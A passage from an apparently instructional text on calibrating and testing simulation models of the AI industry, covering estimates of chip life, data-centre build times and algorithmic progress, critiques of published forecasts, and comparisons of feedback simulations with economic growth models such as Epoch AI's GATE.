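Most of the worked examples so far use round, invented numbers. To describe the real AI industry, a modeller has to replace them with estimates and then test how much the results change if the estimates are wrong.

### Four ways to set a parameter

A parameter is a number that stays fixed during a simulation, such as the average life of a chip. Modellers set parameters by measuring them, by fitting the model to past data, by borrowing values from another industry, or by judgement.

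Measurement is the most reliable way to set the model's numbers, though it still involves assumptions. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to find out how long data centres take to build. It looks for the first land clearing, the first sign that the site is drawing electricity, and when its power capacity reaches one gigawatt. By default it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is complete. It estimates power partly from the cooling equipment, and the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its estimate. The measured construction time also isn't quite the delay that the two-stock investment model needs, because firms may commit money long before anyone clears the land.

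Fitting, or calibration, means choosing values that make the simulation reproduce past data. Modellers depend on it for quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as algorithmic efficiency, which researchers infer from benchmark scores and training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to do this. The weakness of fitting is that several different sets of values may reproduce the same data.

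Modellers often borrow elasticities. The evidence that research gets harder as a field advances comes from industries such as farming and semiconductors, and the usual values in the Bass model come from earlier products. A small error in a borrowed number can matter a lot when the number is part of a loop. In the illustrative model of AI research, a self-loop of 0.4, a core loop of 0.4 and staff growth of 10 per cent a year produced growth of 50 per cent a year. If the true value of the self-loop were 0.2, growth would be 25 per cent. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argue that the debate about self-accelerating software relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. They think experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

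The remaining values have to come from judgement. Nobody has measured how fast AI's lenders revise their expectations, so the rule that they close half the gap each year is a guess. Leaving the link out would also be a guess, because it assumes that expectations have no effect. A modeller can at least run the model with low, central and high values. If the conclusion is the same in all three runs, the guess does little harm.

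### Estimates for the main quantities

Equipment life can mean how long hardware remains a good investment or how long operators keep it running. Fortune (2026) reports that the big cloud companies write off their AI hardware over five or six years, while an analyst named Brightman argues that its real life is much shorter. He counts hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of the purchase price. That test is sensible for an investor, but an operator who has already paid for the chips gains by running them for as long as they earn more than they cost to run, unless power is so scarce that newer chips would earn more from the same connection. A capacity model should therefore remove equipment from the stock when operators switch it off, which may be years after it stopped being a good investment.

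The evidence on when operators stop using AI chips is thin but suggests a longer life. On his blog, Sean Goedecke cites Google's claim to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use. He also cites a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server containing Nvidia's A100, a chip made from 2020 to 2024.

Company accounts are a poor substitute for this evidence because managers choose how long to assume servers will last. In 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Behind the Balance Sheet reports that Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers the same year, citing the pace of AI development as a reason. The investor Michael Burry puts the economic life of AI chips at two to three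 years, according to the National Law Review.

Models of compute growth should keep stocks and flows separate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of new computing power, meaning the chips sold each quarter, at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's total stock tripled in 2025. These figures are compatible. If the stock rose from 100 to 300 units in 2025, firms added 200, ignoring retirements. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, firms add 500 in 2026 and 1,250 in 2027, and the stock reaches 2,050. Assuming instead that the stock keeps tripling would give 2,700.

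Estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that nearly agree, with the compute needed for a given result halving every six to eight months, or falling roughly three- to fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size are held fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 16- to 60-fold a year. This estimate is for the fall in compute needed to match an existing level of capability, and it includes improvements made after the main training run.

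Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count, and the right figure depends on how the model defines its stock. The choice can determine whether the model predicts acceleration. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, AI research accelerates if each point on the capability index raises research effort by more than 15 per cent, and they estimate the actual rise at 9 per cent. Replacing their threefold efficiency growth with 60-fold lowers the threshold to about 4 per cent, so research would accelerate, while using 1.6-fold raises the threshold to more than a third.

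Algorithmic efficiency may not have a single yearly rate of improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Their experiments and literature survey account for less than a hundredfold at small scale, or about 1.5-fold a year. They found that much of the difference comes from algorithms whose advantage grows with compute. A model that treats efficiency and compute as independent would count as purely algorithmic some gains that appear only when developers also have more chips, so it would overstate how fast AI could improve if chip supply stopped growing.

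The wait for a grid connection has the weakest evidence. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives about five years for a typical solar, wind or battery project, including permits, studies and construction. A modeller who uses that figure for data centres is applying evidence from another industry. Completed data centres are also a biased sample, because they exclude sites that never get power.

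| Quantity | Best estimate | Range | How set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment life | 5.5 years in Meta's accounts | 2 to 8 years | Accounting judgement | Hudson Labs; National Law Review; Goedecke |
| Building time, gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | Just over 1 to 3.6 years | Measurement | Epoch AI; GlobeSt |
| Growth of new compute | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | 2.7-fold in 2025; about 6-fold in 2023 | Estimated from chip sales | Epoch AI |
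| Growth of compute used to train leading models | 5-fold a year | 4- to 6-fold | Fitted trend | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic progress | About 6-fold a year | 1.6- to 60-fold | Fitted | Ho and colleagues; *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*; MIRI |
| Grid connection wait | About 5 years | Unknown for data centres | Borrowed from power projects | *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* |

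The range for building time comes from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Building time may not stay constant. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to prepare because firms have to build new data centres and chip factories instead of renting existing capacity. If so, the delay in a long simulation should grow with the size of the orders.

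### Different models with the same past

In the two-stock investment model, firms order $0.64 of equipment a year for every dollar in use and wait two years on average to use it. A fifth of the equipment in use retires each year, and the total in use grows by 23.5 per cent a year. A model with no delay and the same retirement rate grows equally fast if firms order $0.435 a year for every dollar in use, because 0.435 − 0.2 = 0.235. A modeller therefore cannot tell the two models apart using data on equipment in use, however many years the data cover.

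The same is true for any other delay. With an average delay of T years, the equation for the growth rate g becomes

orders per dollar in use = (g + 0.2) × (1 + gT) = 0.435 × (1 + 0.235T)

so every delay has a level of orders that reproduces the past perfectly. The models separate only when something changes. Suppose firms stop all orders when they have 100 units in use. The table gives the results, calculated with very short time steps.

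| Average delay | Orders per dollar in use | Peak after orders stop | Capacity after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.435 | 100, falling at once | 37 |
| 1 year | $0.54 | 107, after 0.7 years | 56 |
| 2 years | $0.64 | 113, after 1.3 years | 78 |
| 3.6 years | $0.80 | 121, after 2.1 years | 103 |

The 13 per cent rise is the one given earlier for a halt to new data centres. Without a delay, there is no rise. A government considering a halt would want to know which model is right, and a perfect fit to past growth wouldn't show that. Data on orders would help, since firms have $0.87 on order for every dollar in use in the model with a delay and nothing on order in the model without one. Measuring the delay would also help. For example, Epoch AI's building time of 2.1 years would put orders at about $0.65 for every dollar in use.

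The same difficulty arises in comparing World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, with real data. According to Guliyeva and colleagues, a comparison with figures up to 2020 found that two of its scenarios matched best, one ending in a severe collapse and the other in a much milder decline. In an earlier comparison, using data from 1970 to 2000, a third scenario had matched best.

### A forecast with a 2.14 per cent error

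*System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, a 2025 conference paper by Moosavihaghighi, simulates the American economy from 2000 to 2035. The model has six reinforcing loops and five balancing loops. In one reinforcing loop, AI investment raises productivity, which gives firms an advantage over their rivals and more profit to invest in AI. In one balancing loop, automation puts people out of work, so consumers spend less and firms cut their AI investment.

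In the run without new policies, AI investment rises from $104 billion in 2024 to $152 billion in 2035, and unemployment reaches 5.2 per cent. The Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), rises from 0.447 to 0.49. In another run, American firms race to keep up with DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese AI model. Investment passes $200 billion, unemployment reaches 6.5 per cent and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.52.

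Moosavihaghighi compares the model's output with past data, reports an error of 2.14 per cent for AI investment, and calls the result a "highly reliable forecast". The figure is the root mean square percentage error, calculated by squaring the percentage gap between model and data in each year, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The comparison covers only years whose data were already available, so it tests how well the model reproduces the past, not how well it forecasts.

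The forecast failed in its first year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US private AI investment at $285.9 billion in 2025, well above the level in any of the paper's runs for 2035. The two sources appear to measure much the same thing, since Stanford HAI's reported growth of 160 per cent implies about $110 billion for 2024, close to the paper's $104 billion.

The forecast depended on when investment would level off. Investment had grown by about 15 per cent a year since 2000, and the model slows this to 3.5 per cent a year after 2024. At 15 per cent, it would reach about $470 billion by 2035. As with the earlier S-curve, data from before growth slows are very little help in predicting where it will stop. A better test would have been to fit the model to data up to, say, 2018 and compare its predictions for the next six years with what happened.

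The small errors for the other variables are not reassuring either. The Gini coefficient rose only from 0.411 to 0.447 in 24 years. If it rose steadily, even a flat line at the average would have an error of just 2.4 per cent, so a good fit is easy to achieve. For unemployment, the reported error of 2.83 per cent is too small to be plausible. With 25 yearly observations, missing one year by 14 per cent would produce an error that large even if all the others were exact. American unemployment more than doubled in 2020 because of the pandemic, which none of the model's eleven loops represents. Moosavihaghighi either compared the model with smoothed data or fed past values into the simulation from outside.

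To simulate a package of AI taxes, retraining and tighter regulation, Moosavihaghighi changes twelve parameters and adds four new mechanisms. One change lowers the sensitivity of jobs to automation from 0.018 to 0.012, on the assumption that retraining reduces job losses. The resulting fall in simulated unemployment partly reflects that assumption. Because the simulation makes all sixteen changes at once, it also doesn't show which policy mattered most.

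The results are also inconsistent. According to the text, investment grows by only about 10 per cent under this package, but the summary table lists $152 billion for 2035 both with and without it. For a more ambitious package, the Gini coefficient in 2035 is 0.37 in one table and 0.42 in another.

### Checking the units and the time step

The quickest test is to check that all the terms in an equation have the same units. In the equation for capacity in use, 0.5O − 0.2K, O and K are in dollars and both fractions are per year, so each term is in dollars per year. If the modeller measured K in operations per second instead, the first term would need another factor, the number of operations per second that a dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, that number has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, so a fixed value would soon be badly wrong.

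An equation can pass this test and still use the wrong measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Electrical power is a third possible measure. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold).

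Checking units is less useful in models of public opinion, where many variables have no units. In Moosavihaghighi's model, for example, social dissatisfaction triggers reforms when it passes 10, or 12 in one scenario, and nobody could measure either threshold.

Checking growth rates by hand can also catch errors. The inequality paper describes the rise in AI investment from $3.8 billion to $104 billion over 24 years as growth of 105 per cent a year. Compounded, that rate would have brought investment to roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. The 105 per cent probably comes from dividing the total percentage increase by the number of years.

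The next test is to halve the time step and run the model again. In the example where orders halt, with a two-year delay, capacity rises by 23.5 per cent after orders stop if the model uses one-year steps, 17 per cent with half-year steps, 15 per cent with quarter-year steps and 13 per cent with very short steps. Long steps exaggerate the rise because a whole step's worth of equipment arrives before the model reduces the backlog. A modeller who never changed the step might mistake part of this error for a finding about data centres.

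### Extreme values and disconnected loops

An extreme-value test sets an input to zero or a very large value and checks for impossible results. The first version of the investment model fails this test because capacity keeps growing even when the equipment earns nothing, a mistake that doesn't show up at ordinary settings.

Moosavihaghighi's "extreme condition test" only doubles and halves the inputs. Actual investment grew 2.6-fold the following year, in 2025, which was more than the test's doubling. A more demanding test would set AI investment to zero and check whether unemployment and inequality still behaved plausibly in an economy without AI.

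Modellers can also switch off one loop at a time, by holding one of its variables constant, to see what the loop contributes. In the version of the investment model with lenders, capacity reaches 442 and then falls to 358 by year 15. If lenders instead keep expecting growth of 23.5 per cent whatever happens to revenue, capacity climbs to about 733 by year 15 and continues towards 800, although customers still spend no more than $100 a year. The bust therefore depends entirely on lenders reacting to disappointing growth. Anyone using the model to predict a bust needs evidence about this reaction above all.

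Switching off a loop can be misleading when another loop would have the same effect in its place. If a simulated power shortage is enough to stop construction, removing a chip shortage changes nothing, and a modeller might conclude that chips never matter. Modellers can avoid this mistake by repeating the test with pairs of loops switched off, at least for loops that limit the same flow.

### Varying the parameters together

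Changing one parameter at a time underestimates the uncertainty. The table shows the two-stock model's yearly growth rate when building time and equipment life both change and orders stay at $0.64.

| Average building time | Equipment lasts 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20.0% | 29.4% | 31.9% |
| 2 years | 15.5% | 23.5% | 25.6% |
| 3.6 years | 11.7% | 18.5% | 20.3% |

Changing one number at a time from the central case gives growth of between 15.5 and 29.4 per cent. Changing both at once widens the range to between 11.7 and 31.9 per cent. After ten years, capacity is three times its starting level at the bottom of this range and 16 times at the top. With a dozen uncertain parameters, a modeller would have a computer draw hundreds or thousands of random combinations and report the spread of results.

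Some of those combinations will contradict known history. According to Guliyeva and colleagues, H. S. D. Cole claimed in 1973 that small changes to a few of World3's coefficients could turn growth into collapse, and that starting the model in 1850 would shift the collapse by twenty years. Defenders replied that anyone who moves the starting date must also refit the other parameters to the historical data. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) cites later work that also found World3 sensitive to its parameters and starting values.

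A modeller should discard combinations of values that get the past wrong, because they are a poor guide to the future. But the remaining combinations can still give different results, as the four delays did after the halt to orders, and this spread is the uncertainty that matters for policy. The AI Safety Camp model of a pause had no sensitivity analysis, so its curves don't show the spread. Moosavihaghighi ran sensitivity tests but leaves them out of the paper for brevity, offering them on request.

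Random draws can also go wrong if the parameters depend on one another. Larger data centres take longer to prepare, so very high orders with a very short delay may be impossible. Drawing orders and delay independently would then fill the upper end of the range with cases that can't happen.

### Checking what the model leaves out

None of these tests can detect a missing variable. To find one, the modeller has to list what lies outside the model's boundary and ask whether including it could change the answer. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, for instance, calls the ability to divide research among many AI workers and recombine the results a missing parameter in models of an intelligence explosion. Without it, every run of a model could give similar results and still show progress that is too fast.

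Guliyeva and colleagues' study of whether World3 can represent data centres shows how much an omission can affect a model's results. They used the 2004 version of the model, which already calculates long-lasting pollution from industry and farming, and added AI as a third source. The model multiplies the share of industrial output that goes to AI by pollution from carbon emissions and electronic waste, which declines over time as hardware improves, and adds the result to the stock of pollution. The rest of the model is unchanged, so any difference from the standard run must come from the addition.

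| Year | Pollution compared with the standard run |
|---|---|
| 2020 | +1% |
| 2040 | +4% |
| 2060 | +22% |
| 2080 | +37% |
| 2100 | +45% |

Pollution peaks later and 4 per cent higher than in the standard run. The percentage gap is much larger in 2100, partly because pollution in the standard run has fallen by then. For example, if pollution in the standard run fell from 100 to 20 while the extra pollution grew from 4 to 9, the gap would widen from 4 to 45 per cent, although the extra pollution had only about doubled.

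Guliyeva and colleagues conclude that World3 can be used to study the effect of computing on the planet. Their result only weakly supports this, since adding a flow of pollution to a stock of pollution was almost certain to raise the stock. They call the study a proof of concept and are open about its limits. Each of their coefficients could be wrong by a factor of ten. If the effect is roughly proportional, the 4 per cent rise in the peak could be 0.4 or 40 per cent.

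The omissions could even reverse the direction of the result. AI in this version pollutes, but it doesn't make workers more productive, raise industrial output, or use up land and minerals. Guliyeva and colleagues acknowledge that these effects could be at least as strong as the one they included. In the standard run, depletion of natural resources eventually causes collapse. If AI raised output and so used up resources sooner, an earlier collapse might leave less pollution in 2100. If it helped industry use fewer resources, the collapse might come later and pollution might last longer. The study can't establish which is more likely, and better estimates of data centres' pollution wouldn't settle it.

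The modellers considered building a separate AI sector, with its own stocks of computing capacity and critical materials, but it would have needed much more data. A model would probably need at least that sector to test whether AI brings the limits to growth closer.

### False precision

Some critics object to putting numbers on vague ideas at all. They argue that a modeller who gives public trust a value of 0.6, or says that a law will cut inequality to 0.42, implies knowledge that nobody has. Words such as "some" and "probably", they say, would at least show the reader how vague the idea is. The economist William Nordhaus made an early version of this objection in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, his 1973 attack on Jay Forrester's world model. According to Guliyeva and colleagues, he dismissed such results as "numerology" because nobody had estimated the equations statistically.

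Forrester and two co-authors replied the next year that Nordhaus had replaced curved relationships with straight lines and compared quantities in different units. They added that the model's purpose was to explore how policies and feedback interact, not to predict exact values. Guliyeva and colleagues side with Forrester, partly because later data have followed several of World3's scenarios. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because some of the best-matching scenarios end in collapse and others do not.

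People who avoid numbers still make assumptions, and equations make those assumptions easier to find. To model the claim that "regulation will keep up with AI", for example, someone has to write down how quickly lawmakers respond. The DNV model gives "demand supply gap" two opposite meanings, which readers can easily miss until they try to program it. Readers can criticize Moosavihaghighi's assumption about how much retraining cuts job losses because the paper prints the old and new values.

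This reply works only if modellers publish their equations and parameters and someone checks them. It also doesn't justify reporting results more precisely than the inputs allow. Guliyeva and colleagues call their figures "illustrative ranges, not calibrated predictions", yet their table gives the increase in pollution in 2100 as 45.35 per cent. Often the safest result is qualitative. In the two-stock model, for example, capacity that was growing will keep growing for a while after orders stop, however long the building delay is. The figure of 13 per cent is true only if the delay is two years.

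## Choosing between a feedback simulation and an economic growth model

In most of the simulations so far, lenders, builders or lawmakers follow rules and react to what has just happened. Economists more often use growth models, in which a production function (an equation for what an economy can make from its labour, capital and technology) determines output, and how much people save determines investment. In many of these models, people plan over the whole future. This difference in how people make decisions can determine whether an AI boom in the model ends in a bust.

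### From investment to effective compute

*GATE*, Epoch AI's growth model, simulates the world economy as AI automates more work. Its three modules turn investment into computing power, computing power into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output. Each year, the output goes to consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research or ordinary capital such as factories, and the spending on AI starts the cycle again.

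The stock of compute, Q, fills through purchases and drains as chips fail or become obsolete:

change in Q over a year = H × hardware bought, at list price − 0.3Q

H is hardware efficiency, the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides (about 10¹⁸ at the start of 2025). Epoch AI bases the 30 per cent loss figure on the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average.

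Fast expansion costs extra because chip factories and their suppliers can't grow overnight. If x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings in *GATE* imply

cost as a multiple of list price = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

Adding a tenth to the stock costs 1.3 times the list price, doubling it costs 10 times, and tripling it costs 39 times. These settings look too severe. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and buyers paid nowhere near 39 times the usual price.

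Effective compute is Q multiplied by software efficiency, S, which starts at 1. Better software improves every machine already running, whereas better chips help only those who buy them. Research raises both kinds of efficiency. For software,

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−0.32) × (research spending)^0.14 × distance to the ceiling

where θ is a constant and the last term falls from 1 to 0 as S approaches its maximum. Software efficiency initially grows by 70 per cent a year. By the time S has risen tenfold, the same spending produces growth of only about 25 per cent, partly because the easy improvements have gone and partly because S is closer to the ceiling. Doubling the spending would raise that to less than 28 per cent. (This takes the ceiling as 10,000, the value in the paper's parameter table. The paper's explanation of the same parameter gives 100,000.)

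Money is the only input to research in these equations, so AI speeds up research only by making the world richer. The equations do not include the direct loop from better AI to faster AI research that Cunningham and colleagues model.

### From compute to tasks, and from tasks to output

The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. By default, AI does 10 per cent of the economy's tasks until effective training compute reaches about 10³⁰·⁵ operations, and it can do all of them at 10³⁶·⁵. Between these points, every tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points. Extra compute at run time can partly make up for a smaller training run. Using 100,000 times as much run-time compute on a task has the same effect as using about 300 times as much training compute.

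The distance between the two thresholds is called the FLOP gap, after the floating-point operations that measure compute. If the gap were three powers of ten instead of six, each tenfold increase would add 30 points and automation would arrive much more suddenly.

Epoch AI's *GATE* builds on Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the transition from AI that does a small part of the economy's work to AI that can do all of it. Both models link automation to effective compute, and *GATE* uses Davidson's estimate that hardware efficiency grows about 5.2 times as fast as research effort, based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. In Davidson's model, AI spending follows growth rates set by the user, with faster rates once AI has done enough to attract investors' attention, whereas *GATE* calculates the spending.

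"Digital workers" run on compute that isn't needed for training. Doing one person's work takes 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10²⁴ for the hardest. With 10²⁸ operations a year, digital workers could therefore replace 10 trillion people at the easiest tasks, such as reading printed characters, but only 10,000 at the hardest.

The tasks then combine into output as complements, so scarce tasks limit how much the others can add. The next table shows how much higher output would be than in an economy without AI if AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts while ordinary capital stayed the same.

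| Share of tasks automated | Nobody can change jobs | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 45-fold |

These figures depend heavily on how easily one task can substitute for another. Epoch AI has no direct measurement of this, so it uses estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour instead. At the two ends of its range, the twofold rise in the table becomes 1.4-fold or 20-fold.

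### An investor who knows the future

In *GATE*, a single imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, chooses all the investment. The planner knows every equation in the model and tries to maximise people's consumption over time, discounting future benefits by about 5 per cent a year. Economists use a social planner because competitive markets would produce the same plan under ideal conditions.

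The computer finds the plan by choosing five values a year for 160 years. It starts with a guess at all 800 values, calculates the resulting welfare, and keeps adjusting them in whichever direction raises welfare. When it finds no further improvement, it reports the first 80 years of the plan.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner in its model invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24 per cent of world output. Actual investment was far lower. The five largest cloud companies had capital spending of roughly $380 billion that year, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. The planner spends so much because the world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages and AI could eventually do all that work, so automating it even a year sooner is worth trillions of dollars.

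The economy in the model grows by more than 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. It reaches 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They tried three changes that make the model more cautious:

- Developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so research attracts less money. This hardly changes investment in 2025.
- The planner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks. Together with the first change, this lowers AI investment in 2025 to about 15 per cent of world output.
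- Workers can't change jobs. With all three changes, growth is still 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap between the planner's investment and actual investment, but take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It seems at least as likely that the model leaves out much of what restrains investors. No company can collect $50 trillion in wages, and nobody knows whether full automation will arrive. The growth results are more useful, because they show that bottlenecks between tasks don't necessarily prevent a large acceleration. Epoch AI advises against treating *GATE*'s outputs as precise predictions and lists calibration with real-world data as further work.

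### Two economies without a planner

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND report on rival economies, Sytsma asks when an early lead in AI becomes permanent. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology (x), deployment (z) and hardware (h). The gaps are natural logarithms of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

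dx/dt = λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(0, z − h)

dh/dt = μy + λ₃h

Each λ is the rate at which a gap would change on its own, closing if λ is negative and widening if it is positive. Deployment improves technology through experience (β), better technology encourages deployment (ρ), and a richer economy buys more hardware (μ). When the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, τ pulls the deployment gap back. The income gap, y, equals x + z if capital adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful. The leader also gets a head start in all three areas for the first three to 24 months before it fades.

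Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that the technology and deployment gaps would each close at 20 per cent a year on their own. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps still close, at about 10 per cent a year. If both are 0.3, the gaps end up growing by 10 per cent a year, even though neither would grow by itself. With λ₁ and λ₂ both negative, the lead widens if

β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

A hardware shortage can also protect the leader. Hardware limits deployment, but the leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment and so improves its technology. If the technology and hardware gaps would otherwise each close at 20 per cent a year, this loop widens them when μ is 0.1 and β is above 0.2, or when μ is 0.05 and β is above 0.6.

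Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random parameter values. The gaps diverged in about 79 per cent of runs, and in about half the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. When capital adjusted quickly, the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year head start.

These shares aren't probabilities, because most of the divergence comes from the range chosen for λ₁. The runs draw λ₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it is positive in about 62.5 per cent of them, and every run with a positive λ₁ diverges. Sytsma acknowledges that the upper limit has no historical precedent, and bases it on assumptions about how much automated research would speed up software and how much of the resulting lead would last. In the roughly 1,500 runs where technology gaps tend to close, more than half converge,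 and only 82 reach a hundredfold gap.

The simulations also test policies that begin once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and its ability to expand, while "ecosystem containment" limits how far its AI spreads to other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

| Policy | Technology lead feeds itself (λ₁ above 0) | Technology lead fades by itself |
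|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps, especially when a technology lead makes it easier to get further ahead. But the model doesn't calculate whether a government would act or how the technology leader would retaliate.

### Electricity in a market that clears

Many economic models assume that markets clear, meaning that prices adjust until demand equals supply. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) applies this assumption to American data centres by adding an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM). GCAM takes economic growth as an input, so it isn't a growth model. It calculates supply and demand for energy and other goods, so data centres compete with other users for electricity.

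The new sector's electricity use is the number of operations multiplied by the energy each one needs. Demand for operations depends on income and price. If efficiency does not improve, electricity use reaches about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, when it is roughly 10 per cent of the American total.

Kim and colleagues assume by default that a 1 per cent rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 2.5 per cent. When they raise that to 3.5 per cent, electricity use in mid-century is about 150 per cent higher. Electricity use changes by no more than 5 per cent when they vary how much demand responds to a 1 per cent change in price, from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. They conclude that price-based policies alone would have limited effect.

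That conclusion may be too strong because these runs hold efficiency fixed. The price of AI computing therefore probably changes little, so it hardly matters how strongly demand responds to price. If the price fell tenfold, demand would rise 1.6-fold with the weakest response and 16-fold with the strongest.

If data centres need more power than the grid can supply, the price in a market-clearing model rises until some buyers drop out, so nobody waits in a queue. In the DNV data-centre model, unbuilt projects pile up while power is short. The market-clearing approach is better suited to periods of decades, because investors have time to build power stations, while the queue is more realistic for the next few years. Kim and colleagues leave local grid limits to future work.

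### Comparing the two approaches

The next table compares the approaches as researchers have mostly applied them to AI. In the lender simulation, described in the section on investment, lenders adjust their expectations to recent revenue growth.

| | Growth and market-clearing models | Feedback simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides investment | A planner, in *GATE* | Lenders and firms that follow a rule, or a fixed savings rate in Sytsma's slow-capital version |
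| Foresight | The whole future, or the odds of a few possible futures | Usually recent experience |
| Do markets clear? | Yes in GCAM; *GATE* has no prices, but total spending can't exceed output | Not necessarily; orders can pile up and equipment can stand idle |
| Delays | Fast expansion costs more, but there is no backlog of orders | Equipment waits in a stock of orders |
| Politics | The user sets taxes or limits | Can be a feedback loop, as in the AI Safety Camp model, but Sytsma sets policy by hand |
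| Parameters | Mostly published estimates, often from other settings | Measurements, fitted values and judgement; Sytsma uses wide ranges |
| Typical behaviour | Smooth acceleration or levelling off, with jumps after news | Exponential growth, S-curves, overshoot, cycles or collapse |

Most of these differences come from habits that modellers could change. Economists have built growth models with construction delays, and could add voters who respond to unemployment. A feedback simulation can include prices that clear a market.

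Neither approach has consistently better numbers, though the judgement calls in a feedback simulation are often easier to see. *GATE* has a source or an argument for nearly every parameter, but its estimate of the compute needed for full automation comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and its range spans eight orders of magnitude. Kim and colleagues doubled their energy coefficient in every scenario to match observed electricity use.

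### One disappointing year

Suppose AI revenue fails to grow for one year. In the lender simulation, capacity and revenue had both been growing by 23.5 per cent a year. In year 1, customers spend only $40, the same as the year before, although the equipment could earn $49. From year 2, each dollar of equipment again earns $0.40.

| Year | Orders without the shock | Orders with it | Capacity without the shock | Capacity with it |
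|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 79 | 44 | 124 | 124 |
| 2 | 98 | 120 | 153 | 153 |
| 3 | 121 | 105 | 188 | 171 |
| 4 | 149 | 150 | 233 | 221 |
| 5 | 184 | 178 | 288 | 272 |

Lenders halve their growth forecast in year 1, and orders are 44 per cent below normal. Capacity isn't affected until year 3, because equipment was already on order. In year 2, revenue jumps by 53 per cent as customers come back. Lenders mistake this recovery for faster growth, and orders rise well above normal. One bad year causes a slump and then a small boom, and capacity is still about 5 per cent below its old path in year 5.

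A planner who knew the bad year was temporary would order almost as much equipment as before, because the equipment would be just as useful in later years and the lost revenue would be tiny compared with world output.

The planner would react to a bad year if it revealed something about the future, but the uncertainty setting in *GATE* allows for very little bad news. The planner may fear that automation will stop at 30 per cent, but every possible path looks the same until then, so a disappointing year before that point teaches the planner nothing. The true path always leads to full automation, so any news the planner gets is good. To study a disappointment, a modeller would have to make one of the pessimistic paths true. The planner would then cut investment abruptly when more compute stopped automating more tasks, and might still have too much equipment.

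Investors in a different growth model could respond to the flat year by weighing the evidence. Suppose they initially think a large and a small AI market are equally likely, and that a flat year is three times as likely if the market is small. After a flat year, they lower the chance of a large market to 25 per cent and cut investment. So a fall in investment after bad revenue doesn't show that investors are making mistakes. Their behaviour in year 2 would be better evidence, because well-informed investors wouldn't mistake a recovery for 53 per cent growth. The BIS working paper on competing firms shows that even a bust can happen without mistakes.

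A feedback simulation doesn't necessarily produce a slump. In Sytsma's model, with μ at 0.05, cutting the leader's income by 10 per cent for a year narrows the hardware gap by only about 0.5 per cent, because lenders don't pull back.

### The same equations with a different decision rule

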